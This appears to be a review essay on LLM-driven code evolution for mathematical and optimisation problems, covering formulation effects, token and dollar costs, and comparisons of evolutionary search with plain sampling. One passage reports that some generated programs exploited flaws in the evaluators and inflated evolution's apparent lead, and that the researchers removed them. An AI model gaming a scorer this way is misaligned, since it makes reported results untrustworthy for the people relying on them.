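*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this effect directly on a problem from the AlphaEvolve paper. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative, and A(f̂) the same distance for the transform. Under some conditions on f, the product A(f) × A(f̂) is always at least some constant C, and the task is to find the largest such C. Each such f gives an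 upper bound on C, so a search looks for functions with a small product.

AlphaEvolve used a formulation from earlier mathematical work:

f(x) = [α₀H₀(y) + α₁H₄(y) + α₂H₈(y) + α₃H₁₂(y)] × e^(−πx²), with y = √(2π) × x

The H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard family. A function of this form equals its own Fourier transform, so the two distances are the same and the search only has to find good values for the coefficients. Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 this way, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues also got 0.3521 with ShinkaEvolve and with each of two simple sampling procedures.

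The next formulation allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the polynomials so that the numbers in the higher ones did not become too large for accurate arithmetic. With it, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The change improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. The best possible bound could not get worse, because the new formulation includes every function in the old one.

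Gideoni and colleagues also set up three problems badly on purpose. In the circle packing problem described earlier, for example, they capped the radius at 0.1, although good packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13. ShinkaEvolve and the two simple procedures all ended at 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the cap.

But a restriction helps if it keeps good solutions and removes most of the others. Romera-Paredes and colleagues showed this by comparing FunSearch with a conventional logic solver on complete admissible sets, running 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each.

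| Method | Largest problem solved |
|---|---|
| Logic solver | 9 coordinates, 5 non-zero |
| Logic solver, with extra constraints designed by mathematicians | 11 coordinates, 7 non-zero |
| FunSearch | 12 coordinates, 7 non-zero |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 15 coordinates, 10 non-zero |

Both methods got further once people had narrowed the search. The constraints for the solver came from studying small examples and from guesswork. The symmetry came from programs FunSearch had found, so a model can contribute to the formulation. Gideoni and colleagues point out that code evolution systems usually keep the formulation fixed during a search. Their experiments therefore show how much a better formulation helps, but don't test whether a model could find it.

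Hints in the prompt are a milder form of the same help. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests circles of different sizes and a partly hexagonal arrangement, and recommends a particular software library for setting the radii. All three of Gideoni and colleagues' runs with this prompt reached the result that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that only stated the task. The samples are tiny. If the hints made no difference, all three runs with hints would still be among the four successes 20% of the time.

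The hints did not help other methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the two simple procedures scored 2.626 and 2.621, compared with 2.632 and 2.636 without hints. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct errors ShinkaEvolve tends to make, and that other methods make different errors.

A function that calculates the largest possible radii for a given set of centres helped more. With the centres fixed, finding the radii is a linear problem that standard software solves exactly, so the search has to find only the centres' 52 coordinates instead of all 78 numbers. In an earlier version of the study, independent sampling with such a function found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 samples.

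If one system's prompt contains expert hints and another's does not, comparing their scores or query counts partly measures the effect of the hints, not just the search methods. The same problem applies to BAG's five established algorithms, because a budget of 100 proposals does not include the decades of human work behind them.

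## How many queries does a search use, and what do they cost?

The number of programs a search tries has fallen from about two million in FunSearch to a few hundred or fewer in many recent systems. The total cost has fallen much less, because each program now costs far more.

Researchers report search budgets in different units. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, compared their searches with published results on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation problems from programming contests. The budgets for the published results were in generations, hours or dollars, but none were in tokens.

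The table below lists figures for single runs, and a dash marks a missing figure. For ShinkaEvolve, the number of proposals comes from Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, and the cost from Gideoni and colleagues. Three works from 2026 supply other rows:

- *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that asks for several programs in one query.
- *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a long AlphaEvolve run.
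- *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyses 121 runs of several open systems.

| Search and year | Task | Proposals | Queries | Tokens | Evaluations | Money and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, 2023 | Symmetric admissible set | 2 million | up to 2 million | – | 2 million | $800–1,400; 250–500 kWh |
| EoH, 2024 | Online bin packing | 2,000 | 2,000 | – | up to 2,000 | – |
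| LLaMEA, 2024 | Black-box optimisation | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| ALE-Agent, 2025 | One contest problem | about 1,000 | – | – | – | $100 |
| ShinkaEvolve, 2025 | Circle packing | 150 | – | – | 150 | $12 |
| Several open systems, 2026 | Mathematics and contest problems | 100 | 134 | 2.2 million | 100 | – |
| OpenEvolve, 2026 | Average of five tasks | 200 | about 260 | 4.6 million | 200 | – |
| TurboEvolve, 2026 | Bound on a function and its Fourier transform | 800 | – | 4.0 million | 800 | – |
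| ShinkaEvolve, rebuilt by Xu and colleagues, 2026 | One contest problem | 27 | – | 600,000 | 27 | about $4 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2026 | Game-playing algorithms | 6,400 | – | 850 million | 6,400 | $5,400 |

The tasks in these rows differ too much to rank the systems against each other. Many short formulas beat best fit at bin packing, while setting a record in mathematics may require finding one rare program. The models also differ, from GPT-3.5 in EoH to Gemini 3.5 Flash in the last row.

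### The cost of a run and the cost of a success

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch needed about two million programs to find the complete symmetric admissible set with 15 coordinates. Repeating the experiment would take two days with 15 copies of the open model StarCoder, each on its own graphics chip, and five servers running 32 evaluators each. They estimated that this would cost $800 to $1,400 on Google's cloud and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder. Each program would therefore take about 1.3 seconds of one graphics chip's time and at most 14 seconds of one evaluator's.

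The estimate is for a run with StarCoder, but only runs with Codey found the complete set, two out of five. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is

cost per success = c / p

Finding the complete set takes 2.5 runs on average, which would cost $2,000 to $3,500 if a run with Codey costs the same as one with StarCoder.

Four of 140 FunSearch runs, or one in 35, found a cap set of 512 vectors. If a cap set run costs as much and uses as much energy as the admissible set run, the same formula gives a rough estimate of $28,000 to $49,000 and 8,750 to 17,500 kilowatt-hours per success.

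This estimate could be far off. The published cost applies only to the admissible set experiment, and a cap set run with one million programs would cost about half as much. Four successes also say little about the true success rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.8% and 7%. A success would then take between 14 and 130 runs. Even if the rate is exactly 4 in 140, a researcher who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs

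ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 4/140) ≈ 103 runs

Success cost much less on bin packing. All ten FunSearch runs found a rule that beat both first fit and best fit, so the cost of a success was the cost of one run. On sequences of 10,000 items, the ten rules used 0.44% extra bins on average, compared with 3.90% for best fit.

Expert hints can also lower the cost of a success. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve succeeded in three of three runs with hints and one of three without. At the $20 per run that Gideoni and colleagues usually allowed, a success would cost very roughly $20 with hints and $60 without.

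### Fewer proposals at a higher price

ShinkaEvolve's $12 run on circle packing made 150 proposals, at 8 cents each. FunSearch's programs cost between 0.04 and 0.07 cents each. ShinkaEvolve made about 13,000 times fewer proposals than FunSearch, but each cost 110 to 200 times as much, so its total cost was 70 to 120 times lower.

The two runs solved different problems, so the ratio does not measure progress in efficiency. The FunSearch figure is also an estimate of the cost of renting chips, while ShinkaEvolve's developers paid for access to commercial models.

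Much of the higher price is under the user's control. For their ShinkaEvolve runs, Gideoni and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 1,024 tokens per query, put two inspiration programs in the prompt instead of four, and used only Gemini 2.5 models. Each proposal cost them between 2.5 and 4 cents instead of 8. They estimate that capable open models cost 5 to 15 times less than the strongest commercial ones.

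Other searches have cost close to ShinkaEvolve's original price per program. ALE-Agent costs about 10 cents per program, based on the $100 and roughly 1,000 programs in the table. OpenEvolve's $390 run in the study by Ishibashi and colleagues works out to 9 cents per program.

A long search can still cost more than a FunSearch run. The AlphaEvolve run on game-playing algorithms combined an outer search with 50 parallel inner searches. The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, read about 300 million tokens and wrote about 550 million. At list prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, the run cost about $5,400, or 84 cents per program. Output tokens, which included the model's reasoning and its repairs of code that failed to compile, averaged about 86,000 per program and made up 92% of the cost.

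The price of a run can also leave out earlier work. Lange and colleagues made only 50 proposals for each of ten ALE-Bench problems, but they started from the best programs ALE-Agent had found, and ALE-Agent's full version costs $100 per problem. Xu and colleagues describe an agent called AIDE85 that works within a limit of $5 per problem, but this doesn't cover the 85 rounds, over about eight days, in which a stronger model rewrote the agent's code.

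### Why a proposal takes so many tokens

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a paper from IBM, examines the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5 mini. The runs used the search methods OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents), and AdaEvolve (which adapts its strategy during the run). The five tasks were circle packing, a geometry problem about triangles, and three problems in managing computer systems. The table gives averages over the tasks, except in the last row, which gives a range.

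| Method | Tokens per proposal | Queries per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 23,000 | 1.3 |
| EvoX | 27,000 | 1.8 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,900 | 1.5 |
| Independent sampling | 4,100–6,100 | 1.0 |

Depending on the method and task, the search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal. On average, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample, which matters when researchers compare evolution with plain sampling. The extra queries are retries after failures and calls that steer the search.

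The IBM researchers ran each method 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run. Each set of 40 runs used between 108 and 309 million tokens, averaging 194 million, or nearly 5 million per run. At the list prices in *AgenticEvolve* for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, 194 million tokens cost between $29 and $116, depending on how many are output tokens. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's prices, they cost between about $290 and $1,750.

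Other measurements of OpenEvolve give similar figures. The 44 OpenEvolve runs in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* used about 25,000 tokens per program. When Xu and colleagues gave OpenEvolve 600,000 tokens per contest problem, it tested 26 programs, or one per 23,000 tokens. This close agreement is partly luck, since a single method's token use varied by a factor of up to 2.4 between tasks in the IBM data. But 20,000 to 25,000 tokens per program is a reasonable first guess for a search of this kind.

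Most of these tokens are input, because an evolutionary prompt adds programs from the population to the task description, which is all that an independent sample needs. If the description has D tokens and the prompt includes m programs with an average length of L tokens, the prompt has about

D + m × L

tokens. With a description of 1,000 tokens and five programs of 1,000 tokens each, the prompt has 6,000 tokens. If the programs grow to 3,000 tokens, it has 16,000.

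Programs do tend to grow during a search. Suppose that the average length starts at L₀ and increases by g tokens with every proposal. The input for a run of T proposals is then about

T × (D + m × L₀) + m × g × T² / 2

The last term grows with the square of T, so doubling the length of a run more than doubles its input tokens, while doing two runs of the original length only doubles them. A search that splits its proposals among several short runs therefore uses fewer input tokens per proposal, but each run has less time to improve on its best programs.

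A longer starting program also increases the number of input tokens a search uses. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, runs on contest problems used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as runs on mathematical problems, because they started from much longer programs.

Xu and colleagues rebuilt ShinkaEvolve and counted every query toward a fixed budget of 600,000 tokens per problem. Inspiration programs, the other programs included in the prompt, filled almost half of each prompt, and the search used 480,000 tokens on its first 20 programs. In one configuration, a quarter of all tokens went to queries that did not write a program, such as checks that a new program differed enough from earlier ones. A simpler search with at most two programs in each prompt used 298,000 tokens on its first 20 programs.

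These figures can change with the model, because models differ in how much they reason. The IBM researchers repeated part of their study with Claude Haiku 4.5, which used 14,000 to 36,000 tokens per proposal, much like GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17,000 to 65,000, of which a third to two thirds went to reasoning. Independent samples also used more tokens with Gemini, so a proposal used only 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sample.

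Counting queries instead of proposals removes little of this variation. In the main IBM experiment, the average query used between 12,400 and 28,100 tokens, depending on the method and task. Token budgets are better, but the price still varies because output tokens cost more than input tokens. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, independent sampling tested 96 programs with 600,000 tokens, 3.6 times as many programs as the rebuilt ShinkaEvolve. But the samples cost about $6.10 per problem and ShinkaEvolve's proposals about $3.60, most likely because a larger share of the sampling tokens was output. Per dollar, sampling tested only about twice as many programs.

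### When evaluation costs more than queries

A search is query-bound if most of its cost comes from the language model, and evaluation-bound if most of it comes from running the candidates. At 8 cents per proposal and the invented chip prices from the first section, the two costs are equal when evaluating a candidate takes 96 minutes on an ordinary processor (5 cents an hour) or 2.4 minutes on a graphics chip ($2 an hour). Most of the mathematical searches described so far are query-bound.

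Designing agent scaffolds is a clear example of an evaluation-bound search. A scaffold is a program that answers a question through several calls to a language model, for example by collecting five answers and choosing the most common one. To score one scaffold, the evaluator runs it on many questions, which takes hundreds of model calls. Lange and colleagues allowed each scaffold up to 10 calls per question and tested it three times on 30 competition problems, so each candidate required up to 900 calls.

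Gideoni and colleagues put the usual cost of evaluating one scaffold at $1 to $10. They estimate that ADAS, an earlier system that designs scaffolds, evaluated about 50 of them in a run that cost $300, or about $6 each. Writing a scaffold costs almost nothing by comparison, so they did not limit how long the model could reason while designing one. They calculate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts per question and cost over 20 times as much as the usual evaluation.

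Google's ERA, a system that writes scientific software, ranges from query-bound to evaluation-bound. It searches a tree of candidate programs, one per node. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the average number of tokens and the average running time per node.

The last column of the table below is calculated from invented prices of $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens, 5 cents an hour for a processor, and 50 cents an hour for the older graphics chips that ERA used.

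| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Minutes per evaluation | Hardware | Evaluation's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Covid hospital admissions | 9,607 | 3,392 | 1.2 | Processor | 2% |
| Forecasting time series from many fields | 15,828 | 9,308 | 53.3 | Processor | 26% |
| Combining cell data from different experiments | 16,171 | 4,183 | 8.0 | Graphics chip | 47% |
| Labelling land use in aerial images | 7,186 | 3,172 | 16.4 | Graphics chip | 75% |
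| Predicting the activity of a zebrafish brain | 16,809 | 8,036 | 192.2 | Graphics chip | 93% |

The table leaves out a sixth task, numerically evaluating difficult integrals, because images in the prompt inflate its token count. The shares depend on the invented prices, and the share in the second row would be higher if the evaluations used many processors at once. The order of magnitude of the shares is more reliable. Output tokens per node vary by a factor of about three across these tasks, while evaluation times vary by a factor of 160.

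The total cost rises in proportion to the number of nodes. Aygün and colleagues used about 1,000 nodes for the integrals. A search of that size on the zebrafish task would take about 3,200 hours of graphics chip time, or 133 days on a single chip. At the prices above, the chips would cost about $1,600 and the model about $114.

Evaluation time was a potential problem even in 2024. When Liu and colleagues used EoH on the travelling salesman problem, they allowed each heuristic up to 60 seconds on each of 64 training instances, or 64 minutes in total. At that limit, a search of about 1,000 heuristics would take 44 days on the single processor they used. The real time was probably much shorter, because the local search also stopped after 1,000 rounds, but faster evaluation would still help more here than a cheaper model.

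Searches with slow evaluations also tend to make few proposals. ShinkaEvolve made 150 on circle packing and 75 on agent scaffolds. According to *ShinkaEvolve*, a summary on Sakana AI's website, 30 were enough to find a better loss function for training one type of language model. Testing such a function requires training a model with it.

Evaluation can also take up most of the time when the search is small. *InterEvolve* (2026) describes a search for reward programs, which guide simulated humanoid robots as they walk and handle objects. CMA-ES tunes the numbers in each program over 192 simulated episodes, and confirming a candidate takes another 192. A run of three rounds makes four or five queries and uses 130,000 to 180,000 tokens, which would cost about 11 cents even if all of them were billed as output at the DeepSeek price above. Each round takes one or two minutes of model time and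 16 to 34 minutes of simulation on one graphics chip, so a model that answered instantly would shorten the search by about a tenth at most.

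## Does evolution beat plain sampling at the same cost?

Evolution usually beats independent sampling at the same cost, but often by only a few per cent. The margin depends more on the task and the model than on the evolutionary method, and the simplest method does about as well as the elaborate ones.

Independent sampling is the natural baseline for evolutionary search because it has no evolutionary component. The model gets the same task description every time, and the user keeps the best program. Evolution costs more per program because it includes earlier programs in the prompt. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the model then writes better programs.

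The simplest way to feed programs back to the model is hill climbing, which keeps only the best program so far and asks the model to improve it. Systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve keep a population of programs instead. Researchers call both methods "evolution", so evidence against large populations can be mistaken for evidence against evolution in general.

### The early evidence

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch on the symmetric admissible set problem with 15 coordinates, with different parts removed. Each version had five runs of about 2.5 million programs. The version without evolution always gave the model the user's original prompt, so it sampled programs independently.

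| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |

The counts are too small to rank the versions. The full system found the largest sets on average, and removing evolution reduced the average size much more than removing the islands did. With a single island, FunSearch still found large sets, though never a complete one. Prompts with a single program were also less successful on cap sets in dimension 8.

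This comparison held the number of programs equal across versions, not the number of tokens. That matters less here than it would for a modern system, because a FunSearch prompt contains only two short functions.

Zhang and colleagues gave independent sampling a much larger query budget than evolution. They asked GPT-3.5 for up to 100,000 heuristics per problem, always starting from the same simple template, and compared the results with a hill climber that made only 500 queries. The problems were the admissible set, two kinds of online bin packing and the travelling salesman problem. Averaged over all four, the hill climber came closer to the best known results than sampling did. More sampling improved the average of the top-ranked heuristics, but the very best ones hardly improved.

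They also compared the hill climber with FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo, using nine models and 10,000 evaluations per run. The ranking of the methods varied with the problem and the model. So by 2024 there was good evidence that feeding programs back to the model helps, but little evidence for any particular way of doing it.

These models were much weaker than today's, and a model that can write a good program in one reply needs feedback less. But *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found similar results with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. The paper ran each method ten times, with 64 proposals per run. Evolution started with 16 independent programs and then made 12 rounds of four mutations. It kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs.

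Comparing equal numbers of proposals favours evolution, because a mutation prompt is longer and so costs more. In the IBM data, a mutation costs 5.7 times as much as a sample on average. At that ratio, evolution's 64 proposals would cost as much as about 290 samples. The flat curve for prompting suggests that the extra samples would not have helped much, but the experiment did not test this.

### Twenty dollars per problem

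Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple procedures on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method $20 per problem. One procedure was independent sampling. The other was sequential conditioned sampling, in which the model writes programs in batches. The prompts for each later batch include a random selection of the programs from the previous batch that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. The process can restart from scratch after a few batches.

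| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 problems | 5 problems |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 problems | 2 problems | 3 problems |

Sequential conditioned sampling thus matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Every method reached the same bound on two of the nine problems, and independent sampling won two of the other seven. If independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were equally good, independent sampling would win two or fewer of seven problems 23% of the time. This is compatible with no difference, but also with a moderate advantage for evolution.

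Independent sampling did worst against ShinkaEvolve on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356, and sequential conditioned sampling 0.0365, which equals AlphaEvolve's result.

All three methods did badly on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. Both simple procedures found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so methods that perform equally well at $20 may perform differently with larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite a study of formal proof search in which experiments cost hundreds of dollars each and a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

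They also tested the procedures on two other kinds of task:

- On ten programming contest problems from ALE-Bench, each method wrote 50 programs per problem. Both simple procedures beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.
- On ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, each method had 24 hours and one graphics chip. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six of the ten. Independent sampling did so on only two.

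Independent sampling's poor result on Kaggle makes sense, because a first attempt at a machine learning pipeline often has errors that the next attempt can fix. The simple procedures were also faster on the mathematical problems, taking one to three hours compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many queries at once.

The main weakness of the study is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem. This is understandable, since running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, but single runs of an evolutionary search are very noisy. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on several tasks. One task, Cloudcast, is to plan how to copy data between cloud data centres at the lowest transfer cost. EvoX had the worst expected score of the three on this task for a single run, but the best when each method kept its best of 40 runs.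 On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40.

Both simple procedures used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve sent some of its queries to the cheaper Flash and Flash Lite. The comparison is fair in dollars, but it cannot separate the effect of the search method from that of the models.

### The expected best of k attempts

A method that makes more attempts has more chances of a lucky result, so a fair comparison needs the score that a given number of attempts reaches on average. Suppose that someone runs a method N times and sorts the scores so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N. The expected best of k runs, picked at random from these N, is

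E_k = Σ_{i=k..N} x_i × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible groups of k runs. The score x_i is the best in a group if the group contains run i and its other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 runs below it, which gives the numerator.

For example, suppose that five runs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The expected score of one run is their average, 4. For two runs, there are ten possible pairs. The best score is 10 in four of them, 4 in three, 3 in two and 2 in one, so the expected best is

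(4 × 10 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 6

For all five runs it is 10. One lucky run largely determines these numbers, so a method with a low average and an occasional excellent run can do worse than another method at k = 1 but better at k = 40.

*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) discusses this estimator, which is correct on average for fresh runs of the same method. A second version allows the same run to appear more than once in a group, which tends to make its estimates too low. In the example, it gives 5.6 instead of 6 for two runs. This version uses the fact that k independent scores are all at most x with probability P(X ≤ x)^k, as *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) derives.

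A fair comparison also has to account for how many tokens each attempt uses. In the IBM data on the Heilbronn problem, OpenEvolve used about 18,000 tokens per proposal, and an independent sample used about 4,100. An OpenEvolve run of 200 proposals therefore uses about 3.6 million tokens, enough for about 880 independent samples.

| Use of 32.4 million tokens | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Nine runs of OpenEvolve | 1,800 proposals |
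| Independent sampling | about 7,900 samples |

In a comparison at equal numbers of programs, plain sampling would stop after 1,800 programs, having used only 23% as many tokens as OpenEvolve.

The prices also show how often a sample has to succeed for sampling to keep up. If half of the OpenEvolve runs reach some target score, sampling does equally well when 880 samples contain at least one success half of the time. If each sample succeeds with probability p, this means

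1 − (1 − p)^880 = 0.5

or p ≈ 0.0008, about one success in 1,270 samples.

### Equal tokens on five tasks

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* applies this accounting to the 600 runs from the previous section. The IBM researchers also drew 8,000 independent programs from GPT-5 mini for each of the five tasks. They converted every evolutionary run into a curve of best score against tokens spent. For a budget of B tokens split across k runs, they took each run's best score at B/k tokens, calculated the expected best score among k of the 40 available runs, and chose the k that gave the highest result. For sampling, they calculated the expected best score among as many programs as B tokens could generate.

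They also removed programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators. Those programs had produced evolution's largest apparent lead. They later repeated parts of the study with two other models. The table gives evolution's expected best score divided by sampling's when both use the same number of tokens. Each range covers OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
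|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Copying data between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat plain sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Sampling was ahead in only one case, by too little to be sure it was better.

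Evolution's lead over sampling was small on most of these tasks, whether the comparison used equal numbers of proposals or equal tokens. The average ratio was 1.085 at equal proposals and 1.069 at equal tokens, so giving sampling about six times as many attempts removed only about a fifth of evolution's average lead. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how the comparison is counted.

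The extra attempts changed so little because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample count raised the expected best score by 0.00% on circle packing and 1.37% on the Heilbronn problem. Even if every further doubling added 1.37%, sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or over 30,000 times as many tokens, to close a 23% gap.

A small percentage difference can also matter. On circle packing, evolution's expected best was between 2.61 and 2.64, so a ratio of 1.04 puts sampling between about 2.51 and 2.53. By comparison, AlphaEvolve improved on the best human packing by only 0.07%. Sampling from GPT-5 mini can produce a reasonable packing but not a record, because more sampling no longer helped. Independent samples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 2.632 in the study by Gideoni and colleagues.

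The comparison stops when the 8,000 plain samples run out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then it has used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution's scores were still rising, so the researchers describe their margins as lower bounds. However, they chose the best number of runs for evolution after seeing the results, which favors evolution because a user would have to guess that number in advance.

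The more serious limitation is the small number of tasks and models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three computing tasks and by more than 50% on the cloud problem, compared with at most 5% for GPT-5 mini. A researcher who had tested only Gemini would have concluded that evolution is clearly worth the tokens it uses.

### Hill Sampling

The most direct argument for simplicity comes from Oracle. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, start from repeated sampling and add one thing, the best program so far. In each round, the model receives the current program x and writes N edited versions of it, independently of each other. If y is the best of these, the next current program is

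- y, if score(y) ≥ score(x)
- x, otherwise

Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good programs. The method has no population, crossover or islands, and the model's weights stay fixed.

With 512 edits per round, Hill Sampling found its best packing of 26 circles in round 14, after 7,168 completions (model replies). This took four and a half hours on eight graphics chips with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The sum of the radii was 2.6359830849, the highest among published methods, compared with 2.6359830774 for the previous best and 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve. The top two scores differ by less than a hundred-millionth, so the two packings are almost certainly the same arrangement with different rounding. The result shows that hill climbing with a small model can match the best published score on this benchmark, but not that it is better than other methods that reach the same score.

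The other two problems are less saturated. Erdős's minimum overlap problem asks how small the largest overlap between a function and its shifted complement can be, so lower scores are better. Hill Sampling reached 0.380898 after 70 rounds, or 35,840 completions, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of integers, Hill Sampling stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, as did every other method Beck and colleagues tried. The starting code searched among integers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. When the search used a different model and a hint about the size of the numbers, with no starting code, it reached 99%.

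Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program. Hill Sampling was better on circle packing. On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched the best Hill Sampling run. Both methods got the same number of completions. This is less of a problem here than for OpenEvolve, because each prompt contains exactly one program.

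The Hill Sampling paper calls its method "a simple evolutionary algorithm" in the text, although its subtitle presents the method as an alternative to evolution. The description in the text is accurate, because the search has a population of one, the model supplies the mutations, and selection keeps the best. With N = 1, it is almost the same as the hill climber of Zhang and colleagues and very similar to the version of LLaMEA that always edits the best algorithm. Hill Sampling's success is therefore evidence for evolution over independent sampling, and against making the evolutionary algorithm more complex.

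Beck and colleagues tested such additions on the Erdős problem. They tried using several of the best programs as parents, adding random or dissimilar programs to the parents, showing several programs in one prompt, and splitting the search into 64 subpopulations. They also tried including the output of the last program. None was significantly better than plain Hill Sampling, and all lowered the score.

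This seems to contradict the FunSearch experiments, in which removing the islands or the second program in the prompt made results worse. Search length may explain the difference. The Hill Sampling runs on this problem normally made 5,120 completions, while the FunSearch runs produced about 500 times as many programs. A short search may end before it gets stuck on one family of programs, so islands would help it less. The problems and models also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

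### Simple and elaborate evolution

Larger studies have compared hill climbing with full evolutionary systems. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search methods using more than 3.1 million model replies. A harness is the software around the model that chooses which earlier programs to show it. The tests covered four open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and three mathematical problems, including circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle, for 12 model-problem pairs.

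Their baseline was a hill climber like Hill Sampling. With the two smallest models, for example, each run made 100 rounds of 16 edits. They then added the parts of OpenEvolve to it one by one, starting with a larger set of parents and ending with inspiration programs, a MAP-Elites grid and several islands. For each version, they estimated how often its best result from five runs would beat the baseline's on at least seven of the 12 pairs.

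The best version was only slightly more complicated than the baseline. It edited the best program so far 80% of the time and a random earlier program otherwise, and it beat the baseline in 91% of simulated comparisons. The complete OpenEvolve recipe beat the baseline in only 3%, the lowest rate of any method. All methods had the same number of model replies, but OpenEvolve's prompts are longer, so it would probably do even worse at equal tokens.

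With 30 methods, one is likely to look good by chance. After correcting for this, Gupta and colleagues found no method significantly better than the baseline across the 12 pairs. Some methods helped on particular pairs, and OpenEvolve helped on one, the Heilbronn problem with gpt-oss-20b. With only five runs per method and pair, the study could easily have missed modest improvements. It also did not include independent sampling, so it can compare complicated evolution with simple evolution but cannot settle whether evolution is worthwhile at all.

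Xu and colleagues compared all three kinds of method, using 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem. In the main test, they ran each method three times on the 40 contest problems of ALE-Bench and scored it by the benchmark's measure of contest performance.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
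| Sequential refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1,429 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, rebuilt | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent refinement writes a program from the problem statement, revises it for up to six rounds using the test results, and then starts over. Sequential refinement revises a single program throughout. Xu and colleagues' FlashEvolve starts most of its later attempts from the best program so far.

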